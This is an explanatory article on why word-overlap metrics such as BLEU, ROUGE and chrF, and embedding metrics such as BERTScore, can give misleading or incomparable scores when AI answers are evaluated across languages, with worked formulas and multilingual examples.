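# Why word-overlap and embedding-similarity scores can mislead when AI answers are compared across languages

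## Scoring generated answers in many languages: the task and three ways a score can mislead

Researchers compare language models across languages by asking them questions and having a program score each reply. The program applies a scoring rule, called a metric, which usually compares the reply with a reference answer written by a person. Lexical metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the words or letters that the two texts share. Embedding-similarity metrics such as BERTScore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a text. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the reply, usually with the question and the reference, and returns a grade. All of these methods produce a number in almost any language, but the same number does not necessarily mean the same quality in Czech as in English.

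*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) collects questions about local knowledge from native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, who also translated them into English. One question, about a Czech truck maker, reads "Ve kterém městě sídlí Tatra?", or "In which city is the Tatra factory located?" The reference answers are "V Kopřivnici" and "In Kopřivnice". Suppose a model correctly answers both versions with only the name of the town, "Kopřivnice". A metric that counts whole words would match one of the two English reference words but neither of the Czech ones, because Czech changes the ending of the name after the preposition "v". A metric that counts letters would give the two answers much closer scores, since nine of the ten letters in the Czech name still match.

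The gap depends on both the word and the metric. For another question in the same collection, about which distillery makes a certain gin, the reference answer is "Žufánek" in both languages, and the gap disappears.

### Why free-form answers need a metric

Multiple-choice tests can be scored the same way in every language, because a program only has to check whether the model picked the right option. But Libovický and colleagues object that people don't give a language model four options when they ask it a question. When the model writes its own answer, several wordings may be correct, and a program that accepts only an exact copy of the reference will reject good answers. Scoring therefore requires some way to decide whether an answer is close enough to the reference.

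Cross-lingual question answering also requires keeping track of which text is in which language. Many systems look up documents before they answer, so there are four texts to track. The table uses Czech and English as an example.

| Setup | Question | Documents | Reference | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language throughout | Czech | None, or Czech | Czech | Czech |
| English version of a local question | English | None, or Czech | English | English |
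| Foreign documents | Czech | English | Czech | Czech |
| Mixed documents | Czech | Czech and English | Czech | Czech, sometimes English |
| Reference in another language | Czech | Any | English | Czech |

*XRAG* (2025) defines a task in which the question and reply share a language but at least one document is in another. This happens, for instance, when a company uses an English knowledge base to serve users in several countries. According to *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025), a model that has to combine documents in different languages may also reply in the wrong language.

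Libovický and colleagues gave models passages from the Ukrainian Wikipedia together with questions about Ukraine. When the questions were in Ukrainian, the passages raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, from 54.5% to 58.7%. When the questions were in English, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 51.2%, and the researchers saw in the outputs that models often answered in Ukrainian despite their instructions. These percentages come from an LLM judge. A word-counting metric would have scored the Ukrainian replies even lower, because a reply in Cyrillic script shares almost nothing with an English reference, whether the reply is true or false. A user who asked in English may well want such a reply marked down, but a single score cannot show whether a reply lost points for its language or its facts.

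### Agreement with people, by system and by answer

Researchers usually check a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. For *CUS-QA*, two native speakers judged each answer independently, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. A correlation coefficient then measures how well the metric and the raters agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

There are two ways to calculate this correlation, and they can give very different results. A system-level correlation measures whether the metric's average scores put the models in the same order as the raters do. An answer-level correlation measures whether the individual answers that people accepted also scored high. On the text questions in *CUS-QA*, chrF reached 0.87 at system level and 0.59 at answer level. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, reached 0.83 and 0.48.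 Translation metrics show a similar drop. In *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of translations with planted errors, COMET, a neural network trained on human quality ratings, reached 0.89 for whole systems and 0.42 for single translations.

A metric can rank models well despite misjudging individual answers, because scores that are too strict and scores that are too lenient can roughly cancel out over several hundred answers. The ranking task in *CUS-QA* was also fairly easy, because raters judged only five models, which ranged from 23% to 59% correct on Czech questions in Czech. A high system-level correlation therefore supports using the metric to choose between models of clearly different strength, but is poor support for using it to pick out wrong answers. And since Libovický and colleagues computed the correlations separately for each country and language before averaging them, even a perfect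 correlation would not show that a score in Czech is comparable with a score in English.

### Three faults that need different evidence

People who call a metric "unfair to other languages" tend to conflate three faults, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

A metric can rank answers wrongly within a single language. If a second model answered the earlier Czech question with "V Praze" ("In Prague"), the answer would be false but would share the word "v" with the reference. A simple count of whole words would therefore rank it above the correct "Kopřivnice", which shares none. A researcher can show this kind of fault without any comparison with English, but needs competing answers in one language and either human ratings of them or certain knowledge of which is wrong. In extreme cases, the metric leaves out most of the text. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports no usable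 correlation for ROUGE on Ukrainian answers, because the default software skips most Cyrillic characters.

A metric can also order the answers well within every language and still use a different scale in each. *XQ-MEval* calls this cross-lingual scoring bias: translations of equal quality receive different scores in different languages. Test theory has a formal condition that rules it out, measurement invariance, which *Position* (2025) states as

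F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is the score, ξ is the true quality (which nobody observes directly), g is the group (in this case the language), and F is the distribution of scores. Answers of the same true quality should have the same distribution of scores in every language.

Correlations within a language cannot detect whether a metric scores different languages on different scales. Adding ten points to every Slovak score leaves the Slovak correlation unchanged but shifts any comparison between Slovak and Czech by ten points. Averages across languages can mislead too. If two systems answer the same questions in the same languages, a constant bonus for one language cancels out, but a stretched scale does not. Suppose system A is truly 10 points better in Czech and system B is 6 points better in Slovak, so A leads by 2 points on average. If the metric doubles all differences in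 Slovak, B's lead there becomes 12 points, and B wins the average by 1 even though the answers are the same.

The *CUS-QA* results seem to include a real instance. On questions about Slovakia, raters accepted nearly equal shares of LLaMA 3.3's answers in Slovak (46.2%) and to the English versions (45.8%), but the Slovak answers got a BERTScore of 0.755 and the English ones 0.269. The Slovak scores are also inconsistent with the Czech ones. The weakest model in Slovak, with 12.8% of its answers correct, got a BERTScore of 0.632, while the best model in Czech, with 58.7% correct, got 0.366. The comparison with Czech is looser because the questions about the two countries differ, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap in the wrong direction to the questions. Libovický and colleagues give no explanation. The cause could as easily be a software setting as something in the languages themselves,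 but either would mislead someone comparing the scores across languages.

Showing that a metric's scale differs between languages requires answers of equal quality in at least two languages, and something other than that metric has to establish that they are equal. The obvious choice is parallel content, meaning texts that are translations of one another, provided the translations are good. Evaluators can also plant errors of the same severity in texts in several languages, as *XQ-MEval* does. LLM judges need the same check, because *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that their scores shift with the language even when the content matches. It warns against comparing the raw scores.

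A translated test may not measure the same thing as the original, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable even if each version is reliable. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examined tests of social bias that researchers had built in English and then translated. Scores on the English items only weakly predicted scores on the translated items. Rewording an item within Hindi or Spanish preserved its score far better than translating it did, so the scores in those languages were not just noise.

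The most specific charge is that an answer scores higher because it is in English. This is a special case of unequal scales, so it needs the same evidence as the general case, plus evidence that English text scores higher than text of equal quality in a range of other languages. It also needs controls for other explanations. English is a high-resource language, one with a great deal of text available for training models. If German and French have as large an advantage as English does over Lao or Sinhala, which have far less text, then the amount of training text explains the pattern at least as well as a preference for English. Differences in script and word endings could also explain it. Unequal scales need not favour English. In the Slovak comparison, English answers scored lower than Slovak answers at the same human-rated correctness, both on BERTScore and on chrF (32.5 versus 39.2 on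 chrF). That result comes from one model on one set of questions, so it does not refute an English-favouring bias elsewhere, but a gap between languages does not establish such a bias by itself.

### When the low score is right

Models perform worse in some languages than in others, so a lower score in one language can be accurate. On questions about Czechia, raters were satisfied with 58.7% of LLaMA 3.3's answers in Czech and 52.5% of its answers to the same questions in English. The chrF score was also lower in English, at 37.8 compared with 42.4 in Czech. The human ratings suggest that the chrF gap reflects a real difference rather than a bias against English, though they do not show that the size of the gap is right.

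Without human ratings, it is harder to tell whether a lower score comes from worse answers or from errors in the scoring. When Libovický and colleagues had the questions about Czechia translated into Ukrainian, LLaMA 3.3's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 30.0%, according to an LLM judge. A drop that large is probably mostly due to worse answers, but the judge is also a language model reading Ukrainian, and its errors affect the 30.0% figure too.

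Even a test that is trivial to score can change in translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, collected about a hundred models' answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages and exam questions in 7, and estimated how hard each item is in each language. On the mathematics problems, the difficulty rankings correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but at only 0.19 between French and Telugu. They then aligned each language with English, using the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank was most stable across languages as fixed points, and checked whether each item became harder or easier in translation than the language's overall difficulty would predict. Much of the instability came from particular items rather than from the language as a whole.

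The method is useful for throwing out items that went wrong in translation. It cannot explain why a language is harder overall, because the alignment removes that difference. The remaining possible causes are the models and the general quality of the translation, plus the metric if the answers are free-form rather than numbers or option letters.

Averaging over languages can hide a real difference even when every language is scored on the same scale. In *Average Is Not Enough*, Pikuliak and Šimko (2023) reanalysed published results for 41 languages in which one method for recognising names in text beat another by 64.5 to 62.1 on average. The winner was ahead only in a cluster of mostly related European languages, which dominated the sample, while the other method was better for the non-European languages. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked this case because it is so clear, and they do not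 expect most papers to look like this.

### Old metrics in current use

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 242 datasets and 219 languages. They count BLEU, ROUGE and exact match among the widely used metrics, and note that researchers developed them largely in English-centric settings. They are concerned about languages with rich word endings or no fixed spelling, where a valid answer may look quite different from the reference. This explanation is plausible, but the review does not measure how much any metric favours English. They also report, from earlier work, that LLM judges often agree poorly with people on low-resource languages.

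The test material is also skewed towards English. In the review, 56% of dataset-language pairs consist of text translated from English. The review sorts languages into six classes by how much data exists for them. The ten languages in the top class have tests in a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests in one to three. The languages in which a metric is most likely to give misleading scores therefore often have the least other evidence to check it against.

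Older metrics are still common in research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, including work that isn't multilingual. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of the machine translation papers used BLEU. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, mostly alongside the older metrics. Yang and colleagues call the continued use of older metrics "metric inertia" and attribute it partly to datasets with a single reference answer, which make overlap the easy thing to compute. They also found that question-answering papers still rely heavily on exact matches with the reference.

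## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count overlap, and why the count depends on the language

Researchers built the older metrics for tasks other than comparing answers across languages. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and METEOR (2005) and chrF (2015) were built for the same task. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. Token F1 became standard through reading tests in which a program copies its answer out of a paragraph.

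All five metrics cut the reply and the reference into pieces and count the pieces they share. A piece is usually an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or characters. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's pieces that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's pieces that also occur in the reply. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). The language affects how the text is cut, because one Turkish word can hold as much meaning as three English words, and Chinese text has no spaces between words.

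### The formulas

*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) uses a pair of sentences that works well for comparing the formulas. The reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" and the reply is "the president spoke to the audience", which leaves out only "then".

BLEU calculates precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, which here gives 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3. It clips the counts, so a reply can't gain by repetition: "Prague Prague Prague" gets credit for one match against "Prague". It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

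BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the reply's length and r is the reference's. The example scores 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51. BLEU uses this penalty in place of recall, which Banerjee and Lavie say it leaves out because recall is hard to define when there are several references at once.

The geometric mean makes BLEU zero for any reply shorter than four words, because such a reply contains no run of four words and p₄ is therefore zero. "In Kopřivnice" gets a BLEU of zero even against an identical reference. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, where the program adds up the counts from all replies before dividing, so short replies no longer make the score zero. But p₄ then depends entirely on the longer replies. Software can also smooth the score by replacing each zero with a small number,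 or skip the run lengths that a reply is too short to contain. The score of a short answer then depends heavily on which fix the software uses.

ROUGE-N is recall over runs of n words:

ROUGE-N = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

The example scores 6/7 = 0.86 for single words and 4/6 = 0.67 for pairs. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that series by the reply's length for precision and by the reference's length for recall. Current software usually reports the F1 of the two, which is 0.92 here.

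METEOR pairs up individual words. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then synonyms. Each word can belong to only one pair. From the pairs it calculates precision and recall, and combines them with nearly all the weight on recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

To take account of word order, METEOR groups the paired words into chunks that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and lowers the score when there are many chunks:

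Score = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

In the example, six words match in two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", and the score is 0.85. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR only on English text, translated from Chinese and Arabic. On the Chinese set, METEOR's system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For single sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331.

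The chunk penalty lowers the scores of short answers even when they match the reference exactly. A one-word reply identical to its reference has one matched word in one chunk, so it loses half its score and gets 0.5. A three-word reply identical to its reference gets 0.98. The Turkish for "in our house" is the single word "evimizde", so a perfect answer would get 0.98 in English and 0.5 in Turkish. The formula alone causes this difference in scale between the languages.

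chrF counts runs of characters. It averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters and combines them as

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for translation software, lists these as the default settings of SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring package. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs.

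Token F1 is the F1 score computed over individual words, regardless of their order. *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 English reading-comprehension questions, set the usual procedure. Its scoring program ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", compares each reply with several reference answers, and keeps the best score. It also reports exact match, the share of replies identical to a reference. People who answered the questions scored 86.8% on F1 but 77.0% on exact match, mostly because they included or left out inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". *BOS Summary* (2026) still follows this procedure for QuAC, an English test of questions in conversation.

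When a metric keeps the best score across several references, adding references can raise the result. Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019) built *MLQA*, a parallel reading test in seven languages, and compared its English results with SQuAD. When they scored SQuAD with only one reference per question, the F1 of BERT-Large, an English language model, dropped from 91.0 to 84.8. A benchmark with several references in English and one in every other language could therefore give English a lead of several points even if the answers were equally good. To avoid this, they kept a single reference in every language.

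### The same answer in different languages

The table applies token F1 to some short answers. The last column gives the F1 of character pairs, ignoring spaces, as a simplified version of chrF.

| Reference | Reply | Correct? | Token F1 | Character-pair F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague | in Prague | Yes | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Praha (Czech, "Prague") | v Praze ("in Prague") | Yes | 0 | 0.44 |
| in my house | in our house | No | 0.67 | 0.59 |
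| evimde (Turkish, "in my house") | evimizde ("in our house") | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| přijel (Czech, "he arrived") | nepřijel ("he did not arrive") | No | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1918 | 1919 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| physician | doctor | Yes | 0 | 0 |

"In Prague" shares one of its two words with the reference, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The Czech reply is equally correct, but the name changes its ending after "v", as "Kopřivnice" did, so the program finds no shared word. A Czech system that answers in natural phrases would score lower than an English system that does the same.

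The wrong answer about the house gets a misleading score in English. "In our house" matches two of three words and scores 0.67, as much as the correct "in Prague". The Turkish reply, "evimizde", scores 0, as a wrong answer should. It consists of "ev" (house), "-imiz" (our) and "-de" (in), but the comparison treats it as a single word that either matches or doesn't. Whole-word metrics are therefore stricter with both right and wrong answers in languages with rich word endings. Whether this unfairly lowers a language's average depends on how often correct replies differ from the reference in their endings, which can't be determined from the formulas.

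Correct answers that share no words with the reference may not be very common in reading tests. Lewis and colleagues examined answers from XLM, a multilingual model, in seven languages, looking only at those that did not exactly match the reference. Only 7% were acceptable answers that shared nothing with the reference, while 39% were completely wrong and 49% overlapped in part. These shares varied little between languages. But in such tests the answer and the reference both come from the same paragraph, so they usually have the same word endings and spelling. When a model writes its own answer, it can use a different grammatical form from the reference, so a correct answer may not match.

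### Word boundaries, endings, order and spelling

Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole sentence as one word. Suppose the reply is "在布拉格" ("in Prague") and the reference is "布拉格" ("Prague"). Splitting at spaces gives a token F1 of 0. Splitting into words, "在" and "布拉格", gives 0.67, the same as for the English pair, and splitting into single characters gives 0.86. The answer is the same each time, so a published score for Chinese means little unless the paper says how the researchers split the text.

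*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) sorts languages by how they build words. In isolating languages such as Chinese and Yoruba, a word typically has one meaningful part. In agglutinative languages such as Turkish, a word joins several parts with clear boundaries. In fusional languages the parts merge, so the "-ó" in Spanish "habló" ("he or she spoke") marks both the past tense and the third person. The paper classes Spanish and Ukrainian as mildly fusional and Arabic and Hebrew as strongly fusional. Whole-word matching suits isolating languages best, provided the program can tell where each word begins and ends.

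English is fairly close to the isolating end and mostly puts small grammatical meanings into separate words, so an answer can earn partial credit for matching one of them, as "in" did in the house example. Separate words also make some differences easy to remove. SQuAD's procedure deletes "the", so it counts "the book" and "book" as identical. Arabic writes its article as part of the noun, so the program treats "kitab" ("book") and "alkitab" ("the book") as different words. Lewis and colleagues extended the deletion to Spanish, German and Vietnamese, but only where articles stand alone, so the Arabic mismatch remains.

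Word order affects only some of the metrics. "Praha leží na Vltavě" and "Na Vltavě leží Praha" are both normal Czech for "Prague lies on the Vltava", with a different emphasis. They contain the same four words, so token F1 is 1. METEOR gives 0.79 because the matched words fall into three chunks. ROUGE-L gives 0.5 because only "na Vltavě" stays in order, and unsmoothed BLEU gives 0 because no run of three words matches. English speakers rarely have this much freedom, so an English reference is more likely to have the same order as a correct reply. METEOR's penalty can also be larger than the change seems to justify. In *Sample usage for meteor*, from Python's Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), "on the mat sat the cat" gets 0.5 against "The cat sat on the mat". The program pairs the two occurrences of "the" so that no neighbouring words stay together, and each of the six words counts as a separate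 chunk.

Different spellings can prevent a match even when the word is the same. Serbian uses two alphabets, and "Beograd" and "Београд" are both correct spellings of Belgrade. They share no characters, because a computer stores the Latin "e", "o" and "a" under different codes from the Cyrillic letters that look like them. Names transliterated from another script often have several accepted forms, such as "Kyiv" and "Kiev". *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the same problem in search engines, where a query may not match a relevant document because the two use synonyms, different word endings or different transliterations.

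### English defaults in the software

Some of the dependence on language comes from the programs and not the formulas, most drastically with ROUGE. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, the documentation of a Python package that imitates Google's rouge-score, describes the default treatment of text as "replacing any non-alpha-numeric characters with spaces". Scrapbox's *rouge score*, a Japanese programmer's notes on Google's code, records that this step removes Japanese text, even though Japanese characters are letters too. Mondshine and colleagues cite earlier work that found ROUGE programs filtering out non-Latin scripts, and *LLM as a Meta-Judge* gives the same reason for ROUGE's failure on Ukrainian answers.

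Many users run Google's code through other packages. One is the ROUGE function offered by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation tools. The function passes Google's code no tokeniser, the program that divides text into words, unless the user supplies one. A Hugging Face developer confirmed this in a forum thread, *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, replying to a user who had assumed the tokeniser was for English.

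Removing Cyrillic letters can also give a wrong answer a perfect score, which is worse than a row of zeros. If the reference is "у 1991 році" ("in 1991") and the reply is "не у 1991 році" ("not in 1991"), only "1991" is left on both sides. Accented Latin letters may be removed too. If the rule keeps only the letters a to z and the digits, as the removal of Japanese suggests, it splits "Kopřivnice" into "kop" and "ivnice". The reference "V Kopřivnici" then also contains "kop", so the two texts match on that fragment by accident.

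METEOR has English defaults of a different kind. *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* (Krishna) uses two tools unless the user chooses others. The Porter stemmer removes English word endings by rule, and WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning. The code looks words up in WordNet without naming a language, so NLTK defaults to English. Hugging Face's METEOR function uses this code. Recent versions of that function also download a multilingual extension of WordNet, but the English lookup does not use it.

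With these settings, METEOR pairs "physician" with "doctor" because WordNet lists them as synonyms. It does not pair the Czech equivalents "lékař" and "doktor", and its stemmer, which uses English rules for word endings, cannot match "Praha" with "Praze". Outside English, this version of METEOR is little more than exact matching with a penalty for word order. Users can substitute another stemmer, but they have to know that the default is wrong for their language.

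METEOR's developers saw the problem early. In *Meteor*, Lavie and Agarwal (2007) released versions for Spanish, French and German, each with its own stemmer, but they found no free equivalent of WordNet for matching synonyms. In *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014), synonym matching is still available only for English, and the Czech version has no stemmer. As a substitute, Denkowski and Lavie built tables of paraphrases from translated texts, on the basis that two Czech phrases probably mean the same thing if both are translations of the same English phrase. On Russian, which they had not used for tuning, Meteor Universal's correlation with human rankings of single sentences was 0.128, nearly double BLEU's 0.068 but still very low.

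Lavie and Agarwal also tuned the formula to human ratings separately for each language. With the settings tuned for overall quality, if the matched words fall into half as many chunks as there are matched words, the order penalty is 16% in English and 71% in French. Each setting may well improve the ranking of translations within its own language, although Lavie and Agarwal had no unseen data to test the French one. But a score of 0.5 in French is no longer equivalent to a score of 0.5 in English. Meteor Universal avoids this by using one set of settings for all new languages, which Denkowski and Lavie learned from about 100,000 human comparisons covering English, Czech, German, Spanish and French.

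Lewis and colleagues had to change even SQuAD's simple token F1 script for other languages. The original removed only English articles and punctuation in the basic English character set, and it split all text at spaces. Their version removes punctuation in all scripts and uses a separate method to divide Chinese text.

### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

One fix is to split text in all languages with the same tool. spBLEU, a version of BLEU that came with the FLORES-101 translation test, uses a single vocabulary of word fragments learned from text in about a hundred languages. It doesn't rely on spaces, so Chinese and Japanese need no special treatment, and two forms of a word can partly match if they share a fragment. But the vocabulary tends to keep frequent words whole and break rare ones into several fragments, so fragments are longer in some languages than in others. One of BLEU's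 four-fragment runs may therefore cover four words in one language and a single word in another, and matching it measures different things in the two.

Lemmatising replaces each word with its dictionary form. "V Praze" becomes "v Praha" and scores 0.67 against "Praha", the same as its English counterpart. Mondshine and colleagues found that changes of this kind can greatly improve agreement with human raters in languages with rich word endings. But endings also carry meaning. Lemmatising reduces both "evimde" and "evimizde" to "ev", so the wrong Turkish answer goes from 0 to a perfect score. Czech dictionaries list verbs in the affirmative, and a lemmatiser that follows them turns both "přijel" and "nepřijel" into "přijet" ("to arrive"), which makes a denial identical to the statement it denies. Lemmatising English would preserve these distinctions because "our" and "not" are separate words.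 Many low-resource languages also lack a good lemmatiser.

Character n-grams need no such tools and work in any script. In the table, they raise the score of the correct Czech answer from 0 to 0.44, but they also raise the English one to 0.83, so the gap shrinks but doesn't close. Scores for wrong answers rise too. "Nepřijel" gets 0.83 although it states the opposite of the reference, and 1919 gets 0.67 when the right year is 1918. Both score higher than the correct "v Praze". chrF itself would give somewhat different numbers because it also uses longer n-grams, but changing one letter or digit would still have only a small effect on the score, however much it changes the meaning.

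Adding references helps with paraphrases if someone anticipates the right wording. With a single reference, "doctor" in place of "physician" scores zero on the whole-word metrics, except METEOR in English, and only about 0.02 on chrF, for the shared letter "c". A reply in a different language from the reference also scores poorly, because only names and numbers are likely to match. "Tatra" in an English reply would match the same name in a Czech reference, but "Vienna" would not match "Vídeň", the Czech name for the city, and no change to the tokeniser would fix that.

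## How cosine similarity and BERTScore compare meaning, and where a preference for English could enter

A program that compares spelling treats "Vienna" and "Vídeň" as different words, but a neural network trained on text in many languages can learn to represent them by similar lists of numbers. Embedding-similarity metrics compare those numbers, so they can give credit for a synonym, a different word ending or an answer in another language without a dictionary or a lemmatiser. However, the score depends on how well the network represents each language, and most networks are trained on far more English than Czech, and even less Nepali.

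### From a text to a cosine

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, compute sentence embeddings in the usual way. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network gives each token a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The vector also depends on the neighbouring words, so "bark" gets one vector in "tree bark" and another in "dog bark". Mean pooling averages the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, the sentence embedding. The program then divides this vector by its length, so only its direction matters.

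Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. With only two numbers per vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

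A high cosine means similar meaning only if someone has trained the network to make it so. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, first averaged the token vectors of multilingual BERT, a Google network trained on 104 languages. The cosines between these averages correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.54 for pairs of English sentences, but at 0.27 on average when one sentence was English and the other was not. They then trained a second network to give both an English sentence and its translation the vector that a good English model gave the English sentence. The best version reached 0.89 on English pairs and 0.84 on mixed pairs.

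This method uses English as the standard that the other languages are matched to, but the match isn't equally good for every language. For pairs of Arabic sentences, the same network reached 0.80.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skip the pooling step. Their metric keeps one vector per token and compares every token of the reply with every token of the reference. Recall takes each reference token, finds the reply token most similar to it, and averages those best cosines. Precision does the same starting from the reply. If x₁…xₖ are the reference tokens and y₁…yₘ the reply tokens,

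R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines the two in the same way as for shared words.

Suppose the reference is "the doctor left" and the reply is "physician left", with these invented cosines:

| | physician | left |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| doctor | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| left | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Recall averages the highest number in each row, (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.78. Precision averages the highest in each column, (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.93. F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.40 for token F1. BERTScore matches greedily, pairing each token with the most similar token in the other text even if that token is already paired. Here "the" and "doctor" both match "physician", which METEOR would not allow. Users can give rare words more weight than common ones.

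For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to avoid this kind of mistake, and its scores agree better with human ratings. On single translations from German into English, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU.

### Rescaling

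In theory BERTScore runs from −1 to 1. In practice even unrelated sentences score well above zero, and all the scores crowd into a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction. For each combination of language and network, they pair up random sentences a million times and take the average score as a baseline, b. A raw score s then becomes

(s − b) / (1 − b)

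so that a typical random pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. An example on PyPI's *bert score*, the download page of the official software, shows how much this changes the number. A raw English F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

The next table applies the formula to two raw scores. The first baseline is the English one, and the other two are made up.

| Raw score | b = 0.83 | b = 0.70 | b = 0.50 |
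|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues say that rescaling does not affect how BERTScore ranks systems, which is true as long as every text has the same baseline. Baselines differ across languages, so rescaling can change the order. For example, a raw score of 0.92 with a baseline of 0.83 becomes 0.53, while a raw score of 0.85 with a baseline of 0.60 becomes 0.63. Rescaling also multiplies differences by 1 / (1 − b), where b is the baseline. This factor is nearly 6 for a baseline of 0.83 but only 2 for a baseline of 0.50, so the same raw gap between two models looks about three times as large in the first language as in the second.

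The correction sets the two ends of the scale, random pairs and identical texts, but it does not ensure that a good paraphrase gets the same score in every language.

Mixing raw and rescaled scores would be worse still, and it might explain the odd *CUS-QA* result in which Slovak answers scored 0.755 and equally accurate English ones 0.269. If the Slovak score is raw and the English one was rescaled from a baseline of 0.83, the raw English score would be 0.88, higher than the Slovak. This is only a guess, but anyone with the original output could easily check it, because the software prints a line showing the network, the layer and whether the scores were rescaled. According to its PyPI page, researchers should publish that line.

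### Different networks for different languages

By default, the BERTScore software picks a network based on the language. English gets RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer English model. Chinese and Turkish each have their own BERT model, and nearly all other languages share the 12-layer multilingual BERT. This default makes sense for someone working in one language, because it gives each language a suitable network, though Zhang and colleagues warn that multilingual BERT is less stable on low-resource languages.

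BERTScore's default settings can mislead in comparisons between languages because they use different networks to score, for example, English and Czech answers. With raw scores, an English reply unrelated to the reference would get about 0.83. If multilingual BERT, the network used for Czech, gives random Czech pairs a much lower score, English answers will look better whatever the AI models wrote. This is the simplest way BERTScore could favour English, and it has little to do with how well either network represents meaning.

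Some published studies use different networks for different languages. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2022) translated English summaries into seven languages and ran BERTScore with RoBERTa-large on the English versions and multilingual BERT on the rest. They compared rankings and correlations rather than raw averages, so the networks' different baselines did not distort the results. But where BERTScore behaved differently after translation, the translation, the change of network, or both could be the cause. For two other metrics, they used multilingual BERT for every language, accepting that another network might match human ratings better in English.

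The software takes one language code per run, which is awkward when the reply and the reference are in different languages. If the code is set to English, RoBERTa-large processes the Czech reply too. Scoring everything with multilingual BERT avoids this and keeps the model the same across languages, though it may still work better in some languages than in others.

### Little training text and many word pieces

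A network's tokeniser breaks up rare words, as spBLEU's does, and in a multilingual network the words that stay whole mostly come from the languages with the most training text. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports a fertility of about 4.4 for Nepali in a tokeniser built for English and Nepali. The developers assumed the tokeniser had seen too little Nepali, but adding more didn't change the number. The cause was a rule, inherited from the English model GPT-2, that ends a word at any character that isn't a letter. Nepali writes most of its vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard doesn't class those marks as letters. So a software default can cause heavy splitting, as can a lack of training text.

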